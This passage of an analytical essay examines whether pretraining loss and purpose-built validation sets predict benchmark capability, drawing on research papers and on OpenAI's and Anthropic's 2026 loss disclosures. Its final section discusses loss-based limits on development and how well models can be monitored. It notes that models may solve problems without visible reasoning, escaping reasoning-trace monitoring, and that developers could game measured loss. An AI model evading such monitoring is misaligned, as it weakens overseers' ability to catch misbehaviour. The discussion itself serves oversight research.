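Here γ is the score from guessing, β is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and α sets its steepness. Only α and β come from fitting. With invented values of γ = 0.25, α = 5 and β = 1.5, a loss of 1.7 predicts a score of 45%, 1.5 predicts 62.5%, and 1.3 predicts 80%.

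Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to 14 open base models, ranging in size from Qwen2.5-0.5B to DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They report a mean squared error averaging 0.00151 across all their settings, or a typical error of about 3.9 percentage points. The fit is close, but it was measured on the same models used to fit the curves, and those models differ widely in ability.

To use SuperValid loss for forecasting, developers also need to be able to predict the loss itself. In a family of mixture-of-experts models with 10 million to 324 million active parameters, all trained on the same data, SuperValid loss fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, as ordinary loss does.

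### Three runs against ordinary loss

Outsiders don't have the text that the 14 open models were trained on, so those models can't be used to test whether SuperValid loss predicts scores better than in-distribution loss. To compare the two directly, Sun and colleagues trained three models with different architectures and data mixtures, then plotted their scores on C-Eval, the Chinese exam benchmark, against each loss. The points from all three runs lay close to one curve when plotted against SuperValid loss, but not when plotted against in-distribution loss.

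This comparison is the main evidence for the claim that ordinary loss fails across training recipes, and it rests on three runs. Measuring many checkpoints doesn't increase the number of recipes compared. Architecture and data also changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them separated the curves.

Loss can also track capability within each run even when the runs don't share a curve. If each run's held-out text matches its own training mixture, the loss depends partly on how predictable that mixture is, so the runs can form separate curves even if loss ranks the checkpoints within each run perfectly. A developer could then still use ordinary loss to follow one run, but not to choose between the three.

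Sun and colleagues also trained a model on 2 trillion tokens, with a small share of synthetic text in the first trillion and a larger share in the second. They measured in-distribution loss and SuperValid loss every 25 billion tokens and, for each loss, fitted a separate curve of score against loss to each half. The two curves for in-distribution loss had a large gap between them at the switch, while the relation between SuperValid loss and scores stayed consistent.

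The result is useful to anyone who changes the data during training, but it does not show why SuperValid's loss remained predictive. If the in-distribution set changed to match the new mixture, its loss would have jumped even for an unchanged model. SuperValid's text stayed the same throughout, but any fixed text would have avoided that jump. The trial lacked a control such as the fixed sample of ordinary documents that Qin and colleagues used.

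The type of change in training data may also have helped SuperValid, because its text is synthetic and the second half of training contained more synthetic text. If that added text included study questions, it could have both lowered SuperValid loss and raised exam scores. A switch to more code or more books would be a harder test.

### What the rewriting adds

To find out which stages matter, Sun and colleagues repeated the knowledge-domain fit on the open models with two simpler kinds of text. One was the retrieved web passages without rewriting, and the other was the benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in. The last column of the table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

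| Validation text | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full SuperValid method | 6.73 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 points |
| Retrieved web text | 2.31 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 points |
| Benchmark questions with answers | 7.29 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 points |

Benchmark questions are the text closest to the tests, so their poor result is evidence against the simplest form of circularity, in which loss on a validation set predicts a benchmark merely because the set contains the benchmark's questions. Some models may have seen the questions in training, which would lower their loss by different amounts. Loss on most of a question's tokens is also a poor indicator of whether a model can answer it.

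The improvement from rewriting is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues wanted text free of benchmark formats, but their expansion prompt allows only multiple-choice questions, the format of all three knowledge benchmarks. A model trained on such questions will predict the rewritten text better and, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for MMLU, score higher on the benchmarks. SuperValid loss may therefore fit the scores better partly because it reflects the familiarity with formats that it was meant to exclude.

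The same Qwen model wrote the concepts and the study material, and 8 of the 14 models in the fit are Qwen models, which may predict text in that style more easily. The losses are also measured per token with each model's own tokenizer, a weakness that Sun and colleagues acknowledge. These biases don't necessarily improve the fit, but they make small differences between model families hard to interpret.

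"Out-of-distribution" also overstates how much the text differs from training data. Developers commonly train on FineWeb, so a model may have seen the retrieved passages before Qwen rewrote them. Comparing models depends on evaluating them all on the same text, which is possible even if that text resembles their training data.

### Is likelihood the problem?

SuperValid loss is an average negative log-probability, like the loss it replaces. If it predicts downstream scores well, then ordinary loss predicts them poorly mainly because of the choice of text, and likelihood can apparently reflect competence when predicting the text requires it.

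Sun and colleagues claim that ordinary loss captures likelihood and not competence, and they cite Liu and colleagues' experiments on models with equal loss as support. But Liu and colleagues found a gap in downstream performance even without distribution shift, so new validation text would not have removed it. This suggests that SuperValid will also miss some differences between models.

### A ranking that agreed 42% of the time

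The Russian technology company Yandex made a second direct comparison. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its technical report on an open mixture-of-experts model, describes how the company chose the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of tokens a model processes between updates. Yandex trained models of about 5 billion and 10 billion parameters with various settings, measured loss on held-out training documents, and took the settings with the lowest fitted loss as the best. It then used a formula to predict the best settings for longer runs and larger models.

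To check the formula, the team trained twice, on 2 trillion tokens each time, first with the predicted batch of 16 million tokens and then with half that batch and a recalculated learning rate. The average benchmark score rose from 63.98% to 64.44% with the smaller batch, which should not have helped if the prediction had been close to the best setting. Ten benchmarks improved significantly, one got worse, and 48 showed no significant change.

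With 59 benchmarks and a 5% threshold, about three would pass by chance, so ten improvements are unlikely to come only from the choice of test questions. But two runs can also differ because of their random seeds, as Magnusson and colleagues saw in DataDecide. The gain is weak evidence that the predicted settings were wrong, and it doesn't identify the cause, since the formula could have had the wrong shape even if the validation text was fine.

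Yandex's team therefore ranked models by their loss on each validation set and compared each ranking with the ranking by average benchmark score. The report gives an agreement percentage for each set but doesn't define it. The most natural reading is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which Magnusson and colleagues called decision accuracy. If four models rank A, B, C, D by score and B, A, C, D by loss, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%.

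*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that this measure is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation. If there are no ties and *a* is the share of pairs that agree, tau is 2*a* − 1.

| Validation text | Reported agreement | Kendall's tau, if agreement counts pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% | −0.16 |
| Selected web documents | 87% | 0.74 |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% | 0.86 |
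| Selected code | 94% | 0.88 |

On this reading, a developer would have done slightly better by tossing a coin than by choosing the model with the lower held-out loss. If the 42% is instead a Kendall correlation of 0.42, loss and scores agreed on 71% of pairs, which is mediocre but not useless. Without a definition of the figure, it is unclear how damaging the finding is.

The report also doesn't specify which models the team ranked. If they shared a data mixture and differed mainly in learning rate and batch size, the 42% would be surprising. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that optimizer settings hardly changed the relation between loss on general text and loss on benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise reports that models trained on a fixed corpus had similar capabilities at equal loss, even with randomized architectures. Models with nearly equal losses could still rank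 in almost any order, but that would make the selected sets' success harder to explain.

Two other results in the Yandex report show loss and scores improving together. In models of 5 billion to 15 billion parameters, replacing one attention mechanism with another lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Changing how layers combine earlier outputs lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by about 3 points. These results don't contradict the 42%, because they compare very different designs and were reported because they succeeded. They do suggest that held-out loss had some predictive value in this project.

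### Choosing sets by their agreement

The figures of 87% to 94% have a different weakness. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* explains that the team selected the code datasets because they agreed with programming benchmarks. High agreement on the same models is partly a result of that selection and does not guarantee the same for new models.

For example, six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and only six of those orders agree with the benchmark ranking on at least 14 of the 15 pairs of models (93%). A validation set that ranks the models at random therefore has about a 0.8% chance of agreeing this closely. But a team that tries 100 independent sets of this kind has a 57% chance of finding at least one that does. Agreement this close by chance quickly becomes rarer with more models.

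Yandex's candidates were presumably much better than random, since benchmark data and relevant web pages are obviously related to the tests. The selection probably exaggerates a real advantage. To measure that advantage, the team would have to choose the sets using some models and calculate agreement on others.

The sets were also meant to settle which learning rate to use, but they gave different values even though they ranked models in nearly the same order. No single set was clearly best, so the team averaged the predictions from several. For a batch of 33 million tokens, the average was 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard deviation of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ from the original held-out documents.

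The team used the higher learning rate for the final model. In a 2-trillion-token test, replacing the baseline settings with the predicted ones raised the overall average from 68.61% to 69.12%. Mathematics scores rose by 3.3 points, while programming fell by 1.3 and reasoning by 1.0. But the baseline settings differed from those selected using held-out loss, so this test doesn't show how much changing the validation text contributed.

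Other projects have found that conclusions depend on the validation set. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares models that read bytes with models that read tokens, using loss in bits per byte. The two groups' loss curves crossed early on one validation set but had not yet crossed on another. Lourie and colleagues found similar reversals between training corpora.

### Learning which tokens matter

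A developer can also keep the same text and give some of its tokens more weight. In the earlier example of ten deciding tokens, a weight of 1 on those tokens and 0 on the other 990 would rank the better model first. The right weights are hard to find for real text.

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, learn the weights from benchmark scores. They calculate a capability score for each model:

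C = −(1/N) × Σ wᵢ ln p(token i | all tokens before i)

N is the number of characters in the validation text and wᵢ is the weight of token i. If every weight is 1, C is the ordinary loss per character. Each benchmark has its own set of weights, which is the same for all models.

A small language model with a scoring layer on top assigns a weight to each token. Ge and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve from C to benchmark scores with the weights fixed, then hold the curve fixed and adjust the scoring layer to reduce the remaining errors. Repeating these steps took one to three hours on a single processor.

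Because the models have different tokenizers, Ge and colleagues first spread each token's loss evenly over its characters, then regroup the characters into a common set of tokens. Suppose a model treats "chocolate" as one token with a loss of 8 bits, and the common tokenizer splits it into "choc" and "olate". The method assigns 3.6 bits to the first part and 4.4 to the second. A model that predicts the two parts separately might have a loss of 7 bits on the first and 1 on the second. The method preserves the total loss, but a weight on one part of the word can apply to loss from the other.

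The validation text consisted of 500 examples from benchmarks and 50 worked solutions to problems from BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Ge and colleagues learned the weights from 38 smaller open models and tested the predictions on ten larger ones, including chat models. The table gives the square root of each mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Unweighted loss | Answer loss |
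|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting reduced the error by a factor of roughly three to five on five benchmarks and increased it slightly on HellaSwag. Ge and colleagues tested models that had not contributed to the weights, so this is better evidence that weighted loss can forecast performance than a fit to known models would be. The unweighted loss in the table uses the same benchmark examples, so the improvement did not come from more relevant text. The table does not include a comparison with in-distribution loss, which nobody could calculate for most of these models.

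Answer loss did worst, which seems to conflict with DataDecide, where the probability of the correct answer was usually the best way to rank training corpora with small models. However, DataDecide compared models that shared a design but had different training data, while Ge and colleagues compared model families from several companies. They suspect that loss on the answer tokens is especially sensitive to each family's training data. Chat models may add to the problem, since fine-tuning can change the probability of a particular wording without changing the model's knowledge.

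Some of the learned weights look sensible. In a puzzle about people swapping colored balls, the heaviest weights fell on tokens that a model can predict only by tracking who holds which ball. But the method chooses weights that predict scores, so a heavy weight does not prove that a token measures reasoning.

Ge and colleagues also trained two series of models on different proportions of the same sources and predicted their scores during training with a typical error of about 1 point. This test is closer to the choice developers face. However, they learned the weights partly from early checkpoints of both series, so the method was fitted to data from the beginning of each run it predicted.

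Token weights did much worse in a three-run comparison by Sun and colleagues, who learned weights from two of the runs and applied them to in-distribution loss. The three runs still did not follow one curve, even though two of them had helped determine the weights. But Ge and colleagues had used text from benchmarks and learned from 38 models. Two runs provide little information about which tokens matter across recipes, and ordinary training text may contain few useful tokens. The failure is a reason for caution about applying the method with little data, but it is a poor test of the method as Ge and colleagues used it.

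### Choosing text by correlation

Benchmark scores can also guide the choice of text without anyone looking at the questions. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured the loss of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites, in bits per byte. For each website, they asked whether the models that predicted its pages well also did well on a benchmark:

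score of website j = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) × (r_k − r_l)

The sum covers pairs of models k and l, where y is a model's benchmark error and r is the rank of its loss on the website, with 1 for the lowest loss. If three models have benchmark errors of 20%, 30% and 40%, and their losses on a website rank 1, 2 and 3, the three pairs add 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 4. With loss ranks of 2, 1 and 3, the score is 2, and with 3, 2 and 1, it is −4. Using ranks keeps one model with an extreme loss from dominating the result.

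Thrush and colleagues used the scores to select training data. They took websites in order from the highest score down until they had enough text, then trained a simple classifier to pick similar pages. If a weighted average of website losses determines benchmark error, training on websites in proportion to their weights brings the training distribution closer to the task, so ordinary in-distribution loss should predict benchmark error better.

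They then trained models of 160 million parameters on the selected text. Across eight tests, their method had an average rank of 1.75 among the methods compared, against 3.75 for random selection. A handmade filter with the right language chosen for each test did slightly better, at 1.38. They also ran larger experiments, publicly registered in advance, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In these, the method helped when it selected from raw web text but not when it selected from text that was already heavily filtered. Training new models is a stronger test than finding a correlation among old ones, and registering the design in advance makes it harder to choose a favorable result afterwards.

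Thrush and colleagues predicted how left-out models would rank on each test, using either weighted losses or a baseline, the plain average of all the website losses. The baseline result is the most useful one for the question of validation sets. The table shows the share of variation in ranks that each method explained. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
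|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| PIQA | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| SciQ | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| LAMBADA | 91.3% | 92.6% |

The plain average uses no benchmark information, yet weighting improved on it by only 1 to 3 points. The weighted loss did better on seven of eight tests, which Thrush and colleagues report as statistically significant (p = 0.035). This small advantage is probably real, but the significance calculation treats the tests as independent, even though they used the same models and four were translations of LAMBADA.

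The plain average uses the same broad text for every model, so this result does not show that in-distribution loss is a reliable predictor. It does suggest that fixed, varied text and a tokenizer-independent unit may achieve much of what purpose-built sets achieve. However, the 90 models ranged from about 33 million to 9 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes high figures easier to get. The predictions were also less accurate for models trained on unusual data, such as code or text written by GPT-4, where a developer would most want a better measure.

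### What each method knows in advance

The methods differ in how much they learn from the benchmarks before anyone measures a new model.

| Measure | Use of benchmark questions | Use of benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution loss | None | To fit a curve |
| ScalingBench | As the validation text | To fit a curve |
| SuperValid | To choose the subjects of the text | To fit a curve |
| Yandex's selected sets | As the text of one set | To choose among sets |
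| Capability Salience Vector | As most of the validation text | To learn token weights and fit a curve |
| Perplexity correlations | None | To weight websites |

A developer who only wants to forecast these benchmarks can reasonably use this information. A loss designed around the benchmarks is still useful if it changes smoothly and works on small models. The circularity becomes a problem when researchers conclude that their loss measures a capability more general than the benchmarks. SuperValid's text covers the subjects of its 16 benchmarks, and its measure of capability is the average score on those same benchmarks. If all 16 omit some part of mathematics, a model can be bad at it without affecting the loss or the average score. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the benchmarks and may inherit such gaps.

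Holding out some benchmarks would test whether a measure works on new ones, just as Ge and colleagues held out some models to test theirs on new models. Sun and colleagues came close to this when they built one validation set from CollegeMath alone and another from three mathematics benchmarks. The broader set predicted scores better, both in mathematics and in another domain. However, a mathematics loss that also predicts scores in other subjects may be measuring general ability, which nearly any good validation set would reflect.

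A purpose-built loss may also stop predicting capability once developers train models to reduce it. Adding Qwen-written multiple-choice questions to the training data would probably lower SuperValid loss, whether or not the model improved at anything else. None of the SuperValid experiments tested this. Thrush and colleagues chose training text by how strongly models' loss on it correlated with benchmark scores. Their small models improved on the target benchmarks, but this doesn't show whether abilities outside those benchmarks improved too.

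## Frontier laboratories' records of loss and capability

Most controlled experiments on loss and capability use models with at most a few billion parameters, because training many large ones costs too much. OpenAI published losses for its own models on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic did the same on December 4. These models are far more capable than those in the experiments. But the laboratories built them as products, so data, architecture, size and post-training can all change from one model to the next, which makes it hard to tell what effect each change had.

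### OpenAI's thirteen losses

OpenAI measures the log-perplexity of its base models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and has measured it on internal code for models from GPT-3.5 on. The table gives the values from OpenAI's chart, as listed in the Japanese news report *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Where a row names two models, OpenAI gives one value for both.

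| Date on the chart | Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.4 | 0.871 |
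| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 |

If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the next token rose from 37% to 47%.

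Loss on a fixed set of private code is not in-distribution validation loss in the strict sense, because the set is not a sample of each model's training mixture. Keeping the text fixed ensures that the loss cannot fall just because the test has become easier, and private code is less likely than web pages to have copies in the training data. But the set covers only one kind of text from one company, so a model could become much better at predicting legal or medical writing without any change in this loss.

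### Pachocki's case for the loss

Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of text. On this view, reinforcement learning draws out abilities that pretraining has already made possible, so progress in compression should track long-term progress in AI. Benchmarks track it badly because they go out of date, while perplexity still separates models from different generations. Today's tests would be almost useless for measuring GPT-2 or GPT-3, and by the time of GPT-4, models scored close to the maximum on tests from that earlier era.

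The chart also pairs some of the losses with abilities: fluent conversation at 0.986, useful programming at 0.871, expert cybersecurity at 0.828, and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, at 0.761. Pachocki reports that breakthroughs on OpenAI's internal test of unsolved mathematics began after the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says nobody knows what they will be.

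The order of these abilities supports the claim that lower loss goes with higher capability over several years. It is weaker evidence that a particular loss produces a particular ability, because OpenAI added the labels after seeing what the models could do. The labels also describe complete systems rather than base models alone. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model, running as about 10,000 agents, had solved a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. The base model's loss does not measure what the reinforcement learning and the 10,000 agents contributed to that result.

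### Kaplan's paired figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied for the company. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve and shows losses alongside a general index of capability. The table's figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
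|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal among the three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal among the three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal among the three | 140 |

The index descends from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it relies on item response theory, a statistical technique that places models and benchmarks on a common scale. Examiners use the same technique to compare students who sat different papers. A simple version predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

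expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting this to a large table of results gives a value of C for every model, even if no model has taken every test. To get a feel for the scale, take an invented benchmark with D = 130 and a = 0.1. GPT-4o would score about 43% on it, GPT-4.5 67%, o1 78% and o3 87%.

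The figures in the table come from AECI, a version that Anthropic computes itself. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion summary, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's published scores. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. Outsiders cannot recompute the scores without the internal benchmarks, and a different choice of tasks would change the results.

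Small differences in the index probably mean little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 an uncertainty interval of about 149 to 157 on the public index. If Anthropic's version is about as precise, the 3-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be noise, but the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to be noise.

### Omitted gains and misjudged base models

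Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that base-model loss leaves out much of what makes a finished model capable, but they don't show more than that. OpenAI's chart gives a single loss value for GPT-4o and o1, which suggests that they share a base model. If so, no measurement of the base model could have distinguished them, and the 15.5-point gap between them comes from what happened afterwards. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers.

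A second reason the loss does not capture written reasoning is that the model must assign a probability to every token of existing text without first writing out any reasoning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. An ability that depends on several thousand tokens of reasoning can therefore improve greatly while the loss stays the same.

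GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.026 lower than o3's but scores 12 points lower on the index. Different post-training confounds this apparent reversal too, since GPT-4.5 was a larger model without o3's training in long reasoning. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o make a fairer comparison because neither reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its index score is 10 points higher, so loss predicts the order of this pair correctly.

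Those two models also allow a very rough estimate of how much the loss could explain. If a loss difference of 0.028 corresponds to 10 points, the 0.002 difference between the base models of GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to less than 1 point, while o3 actually scored 22 points higher. The estimate is rough because it relies on a single pair of models, and because GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, so its post-training had probably improved as well. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 30 for the difference in base models to account for o3's lead.

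So the figures show that loss doesn't capture gains from later training and written reasoning, but not that it is a poor measure of base models. Kaplan seems to accept this much, since he calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models kept improving at a fixed base-model perplexity, which is also evidence that loss misses these gains.

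To test the second claim, a laboratory would have to compare base models on equal terms. One way is to test them without post-training, with a few solved examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. If two of them had the same loss on broad held-out text but clearly different scores, the loss would have failed to reflect some difference between the base models themselves.

Developers could run a better test by giving several base models identical post-training. OpenAI could put the bases of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 through the same reinforcement learning, with the same problems and compute, and then allow each the same number of tokens per answer. If GPT-4.5's base then scored higher, its lower loss would have correctly predicted greater capability, even though o3 beat the released GPT-4.5. If it scored the same or lower, the loss would have failed to predict capability after post-training,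 which is what developers most want it to predict. The small experiments on mixture-of-experts models and on very long pretraining suggest that this can happen, but they can't show how often it does among frontier models.

The closest thing to such evidence from a frontier laboratory suggests that loss does predict capability. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI study of November 10 which found that models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Testing models without written reasoning comes closer to measuring what the base model can do. Still, newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a correlation across successive models is weaker evidence than a comparison of models with identical post-training would be.

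### A steeper fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

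The early points show why the range is so wide. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 the loss fell by an average of 0.026 a year, but nearly three quarters of that drop came in the first year, before GPT-4. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 it fell by an average of only 0.009 a year. The apparent rate of decline in the slow period therefore depends heavily on how much one early model influences the line.

If the fall is real, it could mean that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long investment in research and computing and only part of it to automation, though he acknowledges that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI's staff gave a similar account in another company report, which 日本時事新聞 also describes. For GPT-6 Astra, people had come up with every pretraining idea the staff considered important. For GPT-6.2 Astra,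 some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and some said that Codex had supplied important insights.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic reading. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. On this account the steep stretch is partly a backlog clearing, and the loss should fall more slowly when the backlog is gone. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

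Anthropic's curve gives gw's reading some support. According to Techkoll, METR added in an update that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This difference is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had more catching up to do. The two companies measure loss on different code, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and only loosely. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found that the same improvement in a model can lower the loss on one dataset by nearly twice as much as on another.

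### Index and loss speed up at different times

Capability has not followed loss from year to year. Epoch's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found that three had accelerated, with reasoning models driving the change. Yet the loss of OpenAI's models, excluding GPT-4.5, fell only from 0.904 to 0.888 between May 2024 and December 2025. The loss then began to fall steeply, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index showed a corresponding change in trend.

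The first mismatch is easier to explain, because reinforcement learning raised the index without changing the base models much. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, notes that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning caused both speed-ups, since Anthropic may simply have adopted it later. If so, when the index speeds up depends more on post-training than on anything the loss can measure.

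On December 5, three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain the second mismatch. Models differ both in their base-model loss and in how effectively they use many output tokens, and both indices let models generate as many tokens as are useful. Suppose that better use of tokens added 9 points to an index in 2025 and better base models added 1, while in 2026 they added 4 and 6. The index would rise by 10 points each year, with no break in the trend, even though better base models contributed six times as much in 2026.

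METR presents this as an unfinished research note, and because the idea has two adjustable contributions, it could fit almost any pair of curves. Outsiders could still test it by giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens. If the idea is right, scores should then show a break in 2026 like the one in the loss. If no break appeared, either the loss on OpenAI's code would be a poor guide to general capability over this period, or the fall in the loss would be partly an artifact.

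### Doubts about the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, and brings up the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to about 200,000 with GPT-4o. OpenAI may not have corrected the published values for this change.

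A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.941 instead of 0.913. That increase of 0.028 is larger than the decline from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so the flat stretch could hide progress. But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Publishing the losses in bits per byte would remove the doubt about the tokenizer's effect.

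OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, so their average has a standard error of 0.015 nats over 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 over a million. Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because a difficult passage raises the loss of every model. Sampling error therefore probably doesn't explain a drop of 0.127 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A more serious concern is that a small set may overrepresent a few programs or one coding style, so that improvement on those looks like general progress.

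A change in the share of code in the training data is harder to dismiss. Raschka lists how much code to include among the unglamorous choices that may still improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on code would fall even if the models predicted other text no better, or slightly worse. Lourie and colleagues' comparison of web collections showed that loss on code can be a misleading guide to other abilities.

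METR's break coincides with the point for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and the first model's name suggests a focus on programming. This is at most weak evidence that the data mixture explains the break. Other abilities, such as mathematics, improved in the same period, and training on code may itself help with reasoning. Losses on fixed sets of prose, mathematics and code by other programmers would show how much of the fall is specific to code. If all three losses began to fall faster in early 2026, the data mixture would be a poor explanation.

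### Loss as a basis for shared limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A limit based on loss alone would work only if models with higher loss were reliably less capable or less dangerous, and Kaplan's figures are a serious problem for that assumption. In early 2025, a ban on models with loss below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, at 0.902, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index. This problem remains even if loss ranks base models correctly, because the limit is supposed to restrain finished systems.

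Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The cap itself would then weaken the relation between loss and capability. Any loss-to-score curve fitted to earlier models would underestimate the scores of models with the same loss but much more reinforcement learning.

His remaining objection is that developers can change the measured loss by altering the training setup or the evaluation format. Under a limit, unlike on a leaderboard, a developer would want its model to look worse. A tokenizer that needed 5% fewer tokens would raise a loss of 0.68 to 0.716, above Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, without making the model any less capable. Training on less code of the tested kind could have a similar effect. An outside evaluator could prevent manipulation through the tokenizer by using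 a fixed text and a unit such as bits per byte, but could not prevent manipulation through the training data.

Loss may be more useful for the narrower purpose of judging how well a model can be monitored. Developers look for signs of misbehavior by reading the reasoning that models write down, and OpenAI's study found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A falling loss could therefore be an early sign that this kind of monitoring will become less reliable, even when it is a poor predictor of the model's score on the index. The study calls perplexity an imperfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor. Kaplan proposes instead tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research.
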